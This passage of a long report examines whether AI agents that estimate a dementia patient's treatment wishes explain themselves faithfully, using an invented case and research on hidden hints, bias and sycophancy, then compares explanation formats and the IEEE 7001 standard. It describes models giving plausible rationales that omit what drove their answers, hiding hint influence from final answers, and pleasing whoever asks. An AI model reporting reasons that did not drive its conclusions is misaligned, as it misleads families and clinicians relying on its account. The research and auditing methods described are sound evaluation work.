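A language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in its answer because it produces both the answer and the reason by calculating which words are likely to come next. Once the text contains "she would decline", the likely next words are the reasons people usually give for declining a tube, and a quotation from the patient fits well. The model can write these reasons without drawing on whatever produced its answer, and it keeps no readable record of that. Many developers have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.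 This reasoning can influence the answer, but an early leaning towards one answer can also shape the reasoning.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

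The reasoning can also stay much the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model gave for the same item under two conditions. When the two answers were opposite, the reasoning was still 96% as similar as when they agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

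Researchers usually can't observe what produced a model's answer, so some of them introduce a possible cause and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasoning. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include it. The best-known version of this test is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's test, the hints that influenced the models' answers appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

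Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

The absolute figures depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same runs raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The two methods differed most on a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer. The rate was 53.9% when the reasoning had to depend on the professor's view, and 97.3% when any mention of the professor in the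 expected wording counted.

One of the other hints was a statement that the model had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation. The acknowledgement rate for this hint was only 35.5% by the stricter method and 68.6% by the other. This matters for an agent that works with somebody for years, because it may read its own earlier conclusions. Mrs Lim's agent might repeat an estimate from last spring partly because it had made that estimate, and then cite her words as the reason.

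Young also counted keywords in the chains of thought and in the final answers, which are what a family would normally read. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. "Suppress" may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, but either way a family reading only the answer wouldn't learn about the hint.

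Hint tests have two further weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may name a hint that had no influence. Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, roughly how well an observer can detect bad behaviour by reading its reasoning, is lower than its predecessor's, so following fewer hints doesn't mean that newer models' reasoning is easier to check.

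### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different approach. If an explanation describes how a model decides, somebody who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They gave other language models a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly altered question, and had them predict the new answer with and without the explanation. Their measure is

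gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations removed every error, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped about 2 to 4 percentage points more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. So a model's explanations probably contain some real information about how it decides.

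The average gain was much smaller on questions of value: 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. These dilemmas are very different from choosing treatment for Mrs Lim, but they are closer to her case than a diabetes diagnosis is.

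### Clinical questions

Matton and colleagues also tested three models on 30 medical exam questions. They removed one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, and collected 50 responses to each version. They compared how far each removal shifted the answers with how often the explanations mentioned that information. The correlation between the two was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of uncertainty. For example, in a question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

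Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a larger and simpler version with six models and 150 exam questions. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was lower when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and it was also lower for questions the model answered consistently across runs. Bolla and colleagues conclude that correct and consistent answers often come from shortcuts, which the model then presents as clinical reasoning.

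That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Exam cases often contain more clues than a good student needs, so removing a clue that influenced the answer may not change it. When a model has low confidence, its answer will also change after almost any edit, or after none, which would raise the rate for wrong and inconsistent answers. The 23.3% shows that a single cited concept was seldom necessary, but not that the other 76.7% had no influence. Bolla and colleagues say that their test measures the sensitivity of the output and doesn't reveal an internal mechanism.

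None of these experiments involved an agent estimating a patient's wishes, but together they give a provider good reason to treat an agent's rationale as a claim that needs testing.

### Tests that a care provider could require

A provider can test the agent in the same way if the agent receives the evidence as text that can be edited. If the agent was fine-tuned on the evidence instead, removing a statement means retraining it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that explains odd behaviour in language models by editing the prompt and collecting 30 fresh responses to each version. A full investigation of 5 to 15 edits cost one or two dollars. In one investigation, a model misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two variables. Two years of conversation would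 make the prompts longer and more expensive, but a hospital could probably still afford the test for a decision about a feeding tube.

Repeating the run with nothing changed is a sensible first test, because the later tests are hard to interpret until staff know how much the agent varies by itself. Bolla and colleagues put each question to each model ten times. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of the runs agreed on the answer. The reasons agreed far less. On average, two runs shared only 3% to 14% of the concepts that either one cited. Differences in wording probably explain some of that gap, but if Mrs Lim's agent cites the March answer in one run and her dislike of hospitals in the next, her daughter should hear about both.

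The next step is to check each quotation against its source. A program can confirm that the words appear in the stored conversation, with the right speaker and date. A person still has to read the surrounding text, because "I would refuse a feeding tube" could match the original exactly but leave out the condition that followed. This check can show that the quotations are accurate, but not that they drove the agent's conclusion.

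To test whether the stated reasoning drove the conclusion, staff can remove a statement it cites and run the agent again. They have to remove every trace of the statement, including in the agent's own summary of the conversation and any later message that refers back to it. If the conclusion stays the same, the agent didn't need that statement to reach it. Staff can also remove all personal information to see what the agent recommends by default. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* proposes labels that would disclose these defaults for clinical models, since a built-in preference for aggressive treatment could affect a recommendation without anyone noticing.

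Staff should also remove traits that the rationale does not cite, such as age, religion or ethnicity. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias related to ethnicity, age and diagnosis in a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to bring it out, including on advance care planning. Swapping religious details for those of another religion, while leaving the person's views unchanged, often works better than deleting the word "Catholic" or "Buddhist", because the conversations may still mention a priest or a temple.

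An agent can also refuse to give an opinion because of a trait it doesn't mention. Matton and colleagues asked language models which of two bake sale volunteers, a rich man or a poor man, was incompetent. Two GPT models nearly always replied that they couldn't tell because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, these models often picked one of the men, although the question was no clearer. Similarly, an agent that declines to interpret a religious patient's wishes "because the evidence conflicts" might be reacting to the patient's religion.

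Finally, staff reword the question. When Bolla and colleagues had each exam question paraphrased three times, the share of answers that stayed the same ranged from 49% for the weakest model to 90% for the strongest. The order of the options can matter too. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, told models to act as patients, physicians or operations staff and choose between ways of running an emergency department, and the choices depended largely on which option came first. Staff should therefore ask whether Mrs Lim would want "a long-term tube or no tube", then ask again with the options reversed.

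Asking the agent what would have changed its mind may not show how small a change would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when models proposed such changes, the changes usually did alter the answer but were far larger than necessary. Mrs Lim's agent might reply that it would have concluded otherwise if she had asked for a long-term tube every month for two years. This is probably true, but it doesn't tell her daughter how different the January message would have had to be to change the conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of clinical models, similarly distinguishes citing the facts that support the current answer from identifying a realistic change that would justify a different one, and a model may be good at only one of these.

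### Mrs Lim's estimate, with parts of the evidence removed

In this invented example, each run gives a probability that Mrs Lim would decline a long-term tube, and staff average 30 runs for each version of the evidence.

| Evidence given to the agent | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 |
| Everything except the March 2025 answer | 0.78 |
| Everything except her age and religion | 0.55 |

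Staff should first check whether the differences could be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 30 runs each is 0.10 × √(2/30), or about 0.026. The fall of 0.02 is smaller than that, so it could be chance, but the fall of 0.25 is nearly ten times the standard error and is almost certainly real.

The agent gives the March answer as its reason, but removing that answer hardly changes the estimate. Removing age and religion instead, which the agent's rationale leaves out, changes the estimate a great deal, bringing it close to even odds. The daughter should know this before she treats the conclusion as a report of her mother's own words.

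The 0.55 doesn't prove that the agent stereotyped Mrs Lim. If she had told it that her faith shaped how she thought about dying, her religion is evidence about her, and the fault is that the rationale left it out. If the agent merely applied what people of her age and religion tend to want, its conclusion is largely a prediction about that population, accompanied by a quotation from her. Staff could learn more by removing age and religion separately, and by swapping her religion for another. They would also need to check what else they had deleted, because if Mrs Lim talked about dying mostly when she talked about her temple, removing her religion would also remove most of what she said about dying.

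The small fall without the March answer is also hard to interpret, because items of evidence overlap. Mrs Lim accepted a few weeks of tube feeding in November, and the agent may have inferred from the words "a few weeks" that she didn't want a permanent tube. Suppose that the estimate is 0.79 without the November statement and 0.60 without either statement. Each looks almost irrelevant by itself because the other covers for it, but together they are worth 0.20. One way to divide the credit, known as the Shapley value, averages what an item adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For the March answer this is

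½ × [(0.79 − 0.60) + (0.80 − 0.78)] = 0.105

With these extra numbers, the March answer did contribute, so a rationale that cites it is incomplete rather than false. A hospital that ran only the single removal would have wrongly accused the agent of making up its reason. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten items of evidence have 1,024 combinations. Matton and colleagues admit that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once. Somebody who knows the case would have to decide which statements mean much the same thing and remove those together.

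None of these runs shows whether the conclusion is right. Mrs Lim might well decline the tube for the reason given in the rationale, even if the agent reached its conclusion some other way.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program trained to detect a property from these numbers, such as whether a patient is religious. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. Activation patching comes closer to testing cause by replacing some activations with those from another run and checking whether the output changes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applied this method to the race a model assigned to patients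 in clinical text. In principle, an auditor could use it to change how an agent represents Mrs Lim's religion without deleting any of her messages, avoiding one of the problems with removal.

So far these methods seem to help little in answering the question a family would ask. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into readable descriptions. They gave a capable model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The model predicted no more accurately with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. For one tool, they explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study excluded methods that intervene on the model, such as patching, so it doesn't count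 against those.

Inspecting activations also requires the model's parameters, which the developer has but a hospital that pays to use the agent online normally does not. An outside auditor could inspect them if the developer agreed or the parameters were public. The output is a list of features with approximate labels. Specialists have to compare many cases before they can learn much from it, while Mrs Lim's daughter has one case and perhaps a day or two to decide.

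The tools are more clearly useful to an auditor. Tools of the same kinds helped in earlier exercises where researchers trained a model to hide a particular behavior and auditors tried to find it. Some surrogates worry that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care. If a supplier had trained an agent to favor denying such care, the auditor's task would be more like those exercises than like explaining a single answer. The auditor could then rerun the agent with edited evidence to check any suspicions the tools raised.

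### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of these agents can reply that human surrogates are no better at reporting what drove their conclusions. Respondents in the survey experiment by Nicholas and colleagues tended to recommend what they wanted for themselves, and few surrogates would give that as their reason. Mrs Lim's daughter may say, and may believe, that her mother would hate a feeding tube when the dread is mainly her own.

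This is a good reply to anyone who would reject an agent simply because some of its rationales are unfaithful, because that standard would rule out everyone who could speak for Mrs Lim. It is fairer to compare the hidden influences on the agent with those on her relatives, and that comparison may not favour the relatives.

It is a weaker reason for not testing the agent. The daughter can't forget the March conversation and decide again, so nobody can find out how much it influenced her. Staff can easily have the agent decide again without a piece of information, as often as they like, and it would be odd to skip this check because it is impossible with people. An error by the agent could also affect more patients. The daughter's dread affects one patient, and her brother and the doctor know her and can make some allowance for it. If an agent gives too much weight to religion and leaves it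 out of its rationales, it may do the same for every patient whose family consults it.

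## What forms of explanation suit relatives, clinicians and investigators?

A hospital that has tested the agent still has to explain the agent's conclusion to relatives, clinicians and investigators, who have very different questions. Forms of explanation differ in what they require of the system and in how they can mislead.

### One conclusion, explained in several ways

The table applies each form to Mrs Lim's case. Her answer about dialysis and the effect of changing the January message are also invented, so that every form has an example.

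| Form | How it could read for Mrs Lim | Who could use it best |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | "In March 2025 she told the agent she would refuse a feeding tube 'if I no longer know my family'." | Daughter and son |
| Written rationale | "She would accept a tube as a step towards recovery, but not as a way of living without knowing her family." | Doctor, as a summary |
| Contrastive explanation | "Why a few weeks rather than a long-term tube? In November she accepted a few weeks, and she never told the agent she would accept longer." | Daughter and doctor |
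| Counterfactual | "If she had written 'do everything' after a talk about severe strokes, the agent would have concluded that she would accept a long-term tube." | Son and ethics committee |
| Factor scores | "The March statement raised the estimate of refusal by about 0.1." | Investigator |
| Choices in similar dilemmas | "Asked to imagine kidney failure, she accepted three months of dialysis but not dialysis for life." | Daughter |
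| Reasons for and against | "Against a long-term tube: the March statement. For it: the January message, if she had an illness like this in mind." | Ethics committee |
| What the agent does not know | "The agent has no information about what prompted the January message." | Everyone |
| Answers to follow-up questions | To her son, who asks whether his message counted: "It counted for little, because it names no treatment." | Son and care staff |

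### Her words and the agent's account of them

Quotations are the easiest form of explanation for a relative to check. The system needs the original text with its speaker, date and context, which a fine-tuned model cannot supply. The daughter may care as much about who was listening as about the words, since people tell a son and an AI agent different things. A quotation can mislead, because one vivid line about tubes can outweigh two years of milder remarks that were left out. It also does not show how the agent interpreted what Mrs Lim said.

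A written rationale appears to fill that gap, and any language model can write one, but staff should treat it as unverified until they have run removal tests. It also mixes the person's words with the agent's. Mrs Lim stated a condition in March, but the phrase "a way of living" in the table is the agent's guess at her reason for it. Marking quotations, inferences and assumptions differently would let a doctor tell them apart at a glance.

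Readers can also misunderstand what a rationale explains. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". Similarly, the daughter will ask why her mother would refuse, but the rationale can at best explain why the agent concluded that she would.

Marchegiani proposes that her retriever list reasons for and against in two columns. She concedes that this may leave a family undecided where a single answer could have eased their burden, but she counts it as a strength because conflicting evidence should look conflicting. An ethics committee would probably agree, but a daughter deciding tonight might not, since two columns don't tell her which items apply to her mother now. Mrs Lim's statements are also conditional, so it may work better to sort them by situation, separating what she said about weeks of feeding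 on the way to recovery from what she said about life without knowing her family.

A person's past choices can explain a conclusion without any theory of what the person was like, if someone collected those choices while the person had capacity. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called ACPAgent, which 15 people in four workshops trained to make resuscitation decisions for them. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The study reports 86.7% agreement, which is 65 of 75 decisions if everyone answered all five. NUS Medicine's project description gives the same figure, probably taken from this small study.

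Similar cases mislead when the resemblance is superficial. All five of those scenarios concern resuscitation, an emergency treatment, so her answers are weak evidence about living with a tube for years. Mrs Lim's answer about dialysis looks closer, because there too she distinguished a trial from a permanent treatment, but dialysis leaves a patient able to eat and talk. The daughter should also see any dilemma in which her mother chose the other way.

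### Why this option, and what would have changed it

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) sets out a checklist for judging how well a system explains itself. The checklist includes the contrastive question "why X rather than Y?", and the paper notes that people often leave the second half unsaid. The daughter may be asking why her mother would not want a long-term tube, the son why she would not want every possible treatment, and a nurse why she would want a tube at all. The November statement answers the nurse's question but does little to answer the son's. To answer well, the agent has to compare the options and establish which one the questioner has in mind. Even a good answer can narrow the choice, because an explanation that compares a short trial with a long-term tube leaves out careful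 feeding by hand, which the family may not know about.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. A loan applicant can use one to decide what to do next. Martens and colleagues imagine an applicant whom the bank would accept if she earned $200 more. Mrs Lim can't change what she said, so the useful counterfactuals for her family concern facts that somebody can still find out. Her son can look up what he had asked before she wrote "do everything", and a nurse can watch whether she recognises her daughter. Staff should find these counterfactuals by editing the evidence and rerunning the agent, not by asking the agent to suggest them.

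The scoresheet also includes the reverse question, "how to still be?", meaning what changes would leave the outcome the same. This may be more useful to the doctor, because if the conclusion is the same whether recovery would take two weeks or six, she does not need to wait for a more precise prognosis before using it.

Counterfactual explanations risk showing members of a divided family what evidence would change the conclusion. Martens and colleagues describe a loan explanation that reveals the bank's income threshold. Similarly, if Mrs Lim's son learned from an explanation that one more remark in favour of the tube would have reversed the conclusion, he might report remembering such a remark, whether or not she had made it.

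Factor scores mainly suit investigators. Computing them requires many runs of the agent, and the usual methods only approximate them. Martens and colleagues note that SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, can produce different sets of important factors for the same case if the random starting point changes. A relative could misread even a stable score. The daughter might take the March statement's value of 0.105 to mean that her mother's words counted for about a tenth of the decision, when it is only an average change in the agent's estimate.

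### Gaps in the evidence, and questions afterwards

A statement of what the agent does not know is easy to read but hard to design, because an agent can list only the gaps it can detect. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would apply to every patient, so it would not help with a particular one. For Mrs Lim, it would be useful for the agent to state that it has no prognosis, no observation of whether she knows her family, and nothing from the conversation that led to the January message. If the agent lists fifteen unknowns, the family may miss the two that could change the decision.

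*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) found that users of generative AI wanted this kind of information more when the stakes were higher. The researchers gave users a low-stakes task and then a health query, and asked them to pick the three most useful features each time. The share choosing a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% for the low-stakes task to 44% for the health query.

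Follow-up questions let each reader fill in what the prepared explanation left out. They require continued access to the version of the agent that produced the conclusion and to the evidence it used. Some evidence suggests that lay people can learn by trying things out. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of people steered an AI-controlled cart, which was balancing a pole, through a series of gates. Without any explanation of how it worked, 14 pairs reached a good level of performance in a 30-minute session. But the players could see when the pole fell, whereas a daughter who asks the agent what would happen if her mother's prognosis were better has no comparable way to see that the answer is wrong.

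The agent may also adjust its answers to please whoever is asking (sycophancy). *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests for this with caregivers who push for an inferior option. Some say it is the only one they can manage, and others tie it closely to their beliefs about responsible care. In matching versions, the caregivers express the constraint or belief without favouring any option. A hospital could make a similar comparison by asking the agent about the January message twice, once neutrally and once as a son who says that his mother was a fighter. If the answers differ, the brother and sister could each end up believing that the agent agreed with them. Whatever the result, staff should keep the follow-up answers with the rest of the explanation so that the family can compare them.

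### What the IEEE 7001 standard requires

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the international engineering organisation IEEE, sets separate transparency requirements for different groups of people. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, it appeared on 4 March 2022 and is free to read. It covers care robots and medical diagnosis systems, so it would probably cover an agent like Mrs Lim's.

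Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to write the standard, describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision, in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. It sets out a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels for users below follow Winikoff and colleagues' summary of the standard, and those for investigators follow the draft's shortened version for robots.

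| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General information on how the system works | A recording of the situation before and during an accident |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A dated and timed log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
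| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

*How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from the IEEE Standards Association, shows why level 4 matters to investigators. It describes driverless cars whose recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. For a language model, though, a supplier could claim level 4 simply by saving the model's rationale, which may not contain the real reasons. The drafters debated a related problem, whether a plain log was enough or the system should also interpret it, since an interpretation can introduce errors.

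Certifiers need evidence of how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels the source code and the materials needed to repeat the tests. Lawyers also need evidence about the company, such as an ethical risk assessment. The requirements for bystanders are much lighter. The system must identify itself as autonomous, and at higher levels it must warn people about the data it collects. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that applied the standard to non-expert users, the public and bystanders. The researchers had a robot give people more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room, which is a different task from explaining what a person in care would want.

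Relatives fit badly into this scheme. Winikoff and colleagues report that in the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system, the users are the clinicians, who get levels 1 to 4. On the same reading, Mrs Lim's son would be a bystander. He would be entitled to learn that the agent is an AI system and, at a higher level, that it had stored his messages, but not to an answer when he asks why it gave one so little weight.

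A provider could fix this by treating relatives as users. The draft seems to allow this but doesn't require it, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and want suppliers to give the level for each group. They also show how a buyer can ask suppliers to justify the levels they leave out. In their example, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals explains that its machine behaves in too few ways to need "why" and "what if" answers. A supplier would find it hard to justify the same omission for an agent that interprets a patient's values.

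### What different readers say they need

Recent work supports the standard's view that people need different explanations, but gives reason to doubt that a person's role determines which ones. Winikoff and colleagues don't sort their questions by stakeholder, citing earlier interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles that weren't their own. Mrs Lim's daughter, for example, is both a relative and the appointed surrogate, and may become a complainant if things go badly, so she could want a quotation this week and the full log next year.

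Unlike the standard's requirements for explanation, the scoresheet also covers how anyone knows that an explanation reflects the system's real reasons, how confident the system is, and how far the explanation generalises. When Winikoff and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT as a guide to activities for visitors to a city, the model answered a wide range of question types, but they found no information on whether its explanations matched its actual reasons. A buyer who checked only which questions it could answer would have missed this gap. So far only the scoresheet's developers have used it, so it is unclear whether hospital staff would complete it in the same way.

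The largest comparison between groups is Smith and colleagues' survey of 400 people: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. All three groups rated all 13 transparency features as important and put accuracy and privacy near the top of what they wanted. But only 28% of users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the percentage of people who said it was available from its importance on a scale of 0 to 100. Among users, the gap for an indication of confidence was 55 points. Documentation seems to do little to close such gaps, since only 29% of users had heard of system cards, the technical reports that developers publish about their models.

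The low-stakes task gives some idea of what lay readers look for first. Sources were among the three most useful features for 72% of users, compared with 48% of builders. Plain explanations and confidence were the other favourites in every group. This fits the idea of giving a daughter quotations before scores, but the surveyed users were judging answers to their own questions, and the survey had no group for people affected by a system that somebody else had used.

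The evidence on clinicians is a little more direct. Doctors interviewed for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) used information from an AI system to understand patients' needs and priorities, and one described using it to talk with spouses, children and people holding medical power of attorney. One participant said answers to medical questions had to be quick. Relatives may therefore hear much of the explanation from a hurried doctor, which is a reason to give doctors wording they can safely repeat.

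Most of this section's advice on explanations for relatives is inferred from research with other lay readers. Nobody appears to have shown relatives an agent's explanation of what their own family member would want and asked which form they needed. The surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had relevant experience, but they heard a description of a population predictor that didn't yet exist. Sim and colleagues' participants were planning their own care, although 13 of the 15 had close family or friends with a life-limiting illness. Until someone tests such explanations with relatives, a provider should try out its own on a few families before relying on them.

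### One sentence, then a page, then the record

A layered explanation starts with one sentence, expands to a short page, and ends with the full record. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, cites earlier reviews in which most explanations were still static. The interactive ones often paired text with a control for requesting more detail. Layering suits families because a daughter may have two minutes now and an evening later.

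Many people will read only the first layer. It can omit detail, but not anything that would change how much weight a sensible reader gives the conclusion. In Mrs Lim's case, that includes the two conditions, the possible conflict with the January message, and the removal test's finding that her age and religion mattered. Each clause in this layer should link to the part of the page and the record that supports it. The page would give the three quotations with their dates, the contrastive explanation, and what the agent doesn't know. The record would hold the whole path from evidence to conclusion.

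| Reader | First layer |
|---|---|
| Daughter | "The agent's reading is that your mother would accept a few weeks of tube feeding if doctors expected her to recover, but not a long-term tube if she no longer knew her family; her age and religion affected this reading, and her January message to your brother may mean that she wanted more." |
| Doctor | "This is an AI agent's interpretation and not an advance directive: Mrs Lim would accept tube feeding for a few weeks if you expect recovery, and decline it long term if she no longer knows her family, but her age and religion affected the result and a later message ('do everything') may conflict with it." |
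| Ethics committee | "From two conditional statements made in 2025, the agent infers that Mrs Lim would accept a few weeks of tube feeding if recovery is expected and decline a long-term tube if she no longer knows her family; a message of January 2026 may conflict with this, and removing her age and religion lowers the estimate of refusal from 80% to 55%." |

Somebody can check that the three explanations agree by listing the claims in each and comparing them. All three give the same two options with the same two conditions, and all mention the January message and the influence of age and religion. Only the committee's version includes numbers, and these don't contradict the other two. All three use "a few weeks" rather than "short trial", which a doctor might take to mean ten days and a family might take to mean three months. The agent's own conclusion was simply that the patient would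 decline a long-term tube. If the doctor had received that version and the daughter had received the one above, they could have argued at the bedside about a condition that only the daughter had seen.

The comparison also shows that all three versions have the same gap. Mrs Lim might still know her family but have no prospect of eating normally again, and then neither her March refusal nor her November acceptance would apply. This may be the hardest case for the family, so the gap should be stated prominently on the short page. If she turns out to be in that situation, it should be stated in the first layer too.

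### Voice, tone and percentages

A model fine-tuned on someone's messages could deliver its conclusions in that person's own style. The original P4 proposal does not specify the form of the output, but Marchegiani thinks this is a plausible way to build it. She objects to the idea, imagining the model writing "please just let me go" to relatives who recognise the patient's turn of phrase. The familiar voice adds an emotional charge that makes any real evidence behind the sentence harder to judge, and if there is no such evidence, it makes a guess sound like the patient's wish. Her remedy is to have another model rephrase the output in a neutral tone, though she doesn't think this solves the deeper problems with predictors.

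Her objection seems right, and other work supports it. Sim and colleagues cite research in which emotional framing and communication style particularly swayed non-experts, and personas speaking as somebody's "future self" had more emotional force. *CareMirror* (2026) studied tools that inform clinicians about the wellbeing of people caring for a relative with dementia. These caregivers similarly worried that automated summaries might misrepresent them, and one trusted the technology more when a clinician stayed involved. Mrs Lim's agent should therefore write about her in the third person and use her words only inside quotation marks, with a date.

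An explanation can be neutral without being cold. Some participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops wanted softer or more graphical output, and Winfield and colleagues also note that diagrams can matter as much as text. Designers can soften how the agent introduces a conclusion, for instance by acknowledging that it is hard to read, but they should not accidentally make the conclusion itself less certain by changing "she would decline" to "she may have preferred not to". Graphics can also mislead. A timeline of Mrs Lim's three statements would be easy to follow, but it would put "do everything" at the end, where it would look like her final word.

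Percentages cause a different kind of misunderstanding. If the daughter is told that there is an "80% chance that she would refuse", she might think that her mother was 80% decided, that 80% of her mother's remarks were against the tube, or that the agent is right 80% of the time. In the invented test, the figure was only the average of 30 runs. A population predictor's percentage would instead describe how similar people answered, and Funer and Hempeler point out that its accuracy claims concern an "average person". One woman in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, who had made decisions for her father, would have treated the result as "what the stats say" and then looked for other facts, which is the right approach.

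Staff should explain what the number counts. For a population predictor, they could write: "Of 100 people of similar age and health who answered a survey, about 80 said they would refuse. We can't tell from this whether your mother would have been one of them." For Mrs Lim's agent, they could say "when the agent gave estimates like this for other people, it was right about eight times in ten", but only if somebody had tested it on people who could confirm the answer. Without such a test, the number is better left out of the first layer of the daughter's explanation. If she asks for it, staff should give her both figures: "The agent's estimate was 80%, and it fell to 55% without your mother's age and religion. Nobody has checked how often such estimates are right."

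## Do explanations help readers judge the agent, or only persuade them?

Mrs Lim's daughter will probably trust the agent more after reading the short page that quotes her mother. That helps only if the agent has understood her mother's values correctly. A good explanation leads relatives and clinicians to accept the agent's sound conclusions and reject its unsound ones, while an explanation that only raises trust leads them to accept both.

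### Measuring whether readers can tell

Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance. To measure it, they ask a reader for her own answer, show her the system's answer, and let her change her mind. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues. In simpler terms than theirs, the rates are:

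adoption = times she switched to the system's correct answer / times she was wrong and the system was right

resistance = times she kept her own correct answer / times she was right and the system was wrong

A perfect judge would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. Somebody who always followed the system would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, but could still have fairly high average accuracy if the system was usually right.

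Resistance matters a great deal for an agent that interprets values, because the few accuracy figures available suggest that such systems are only about as accurate as relatives. Suppose a daughter and an agent each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her mother, and each gets 70 right. If both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10, then each is right alone on 20. These two counts are always equal when the daughter and the agent are equally accurate. An explanation that makes her defer more often, but no more selectively, will therefore add as many errors as it removes. The same deference would reduce her errors if the agent were much more accurate than she is.

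### What the ACPAgent figure counts

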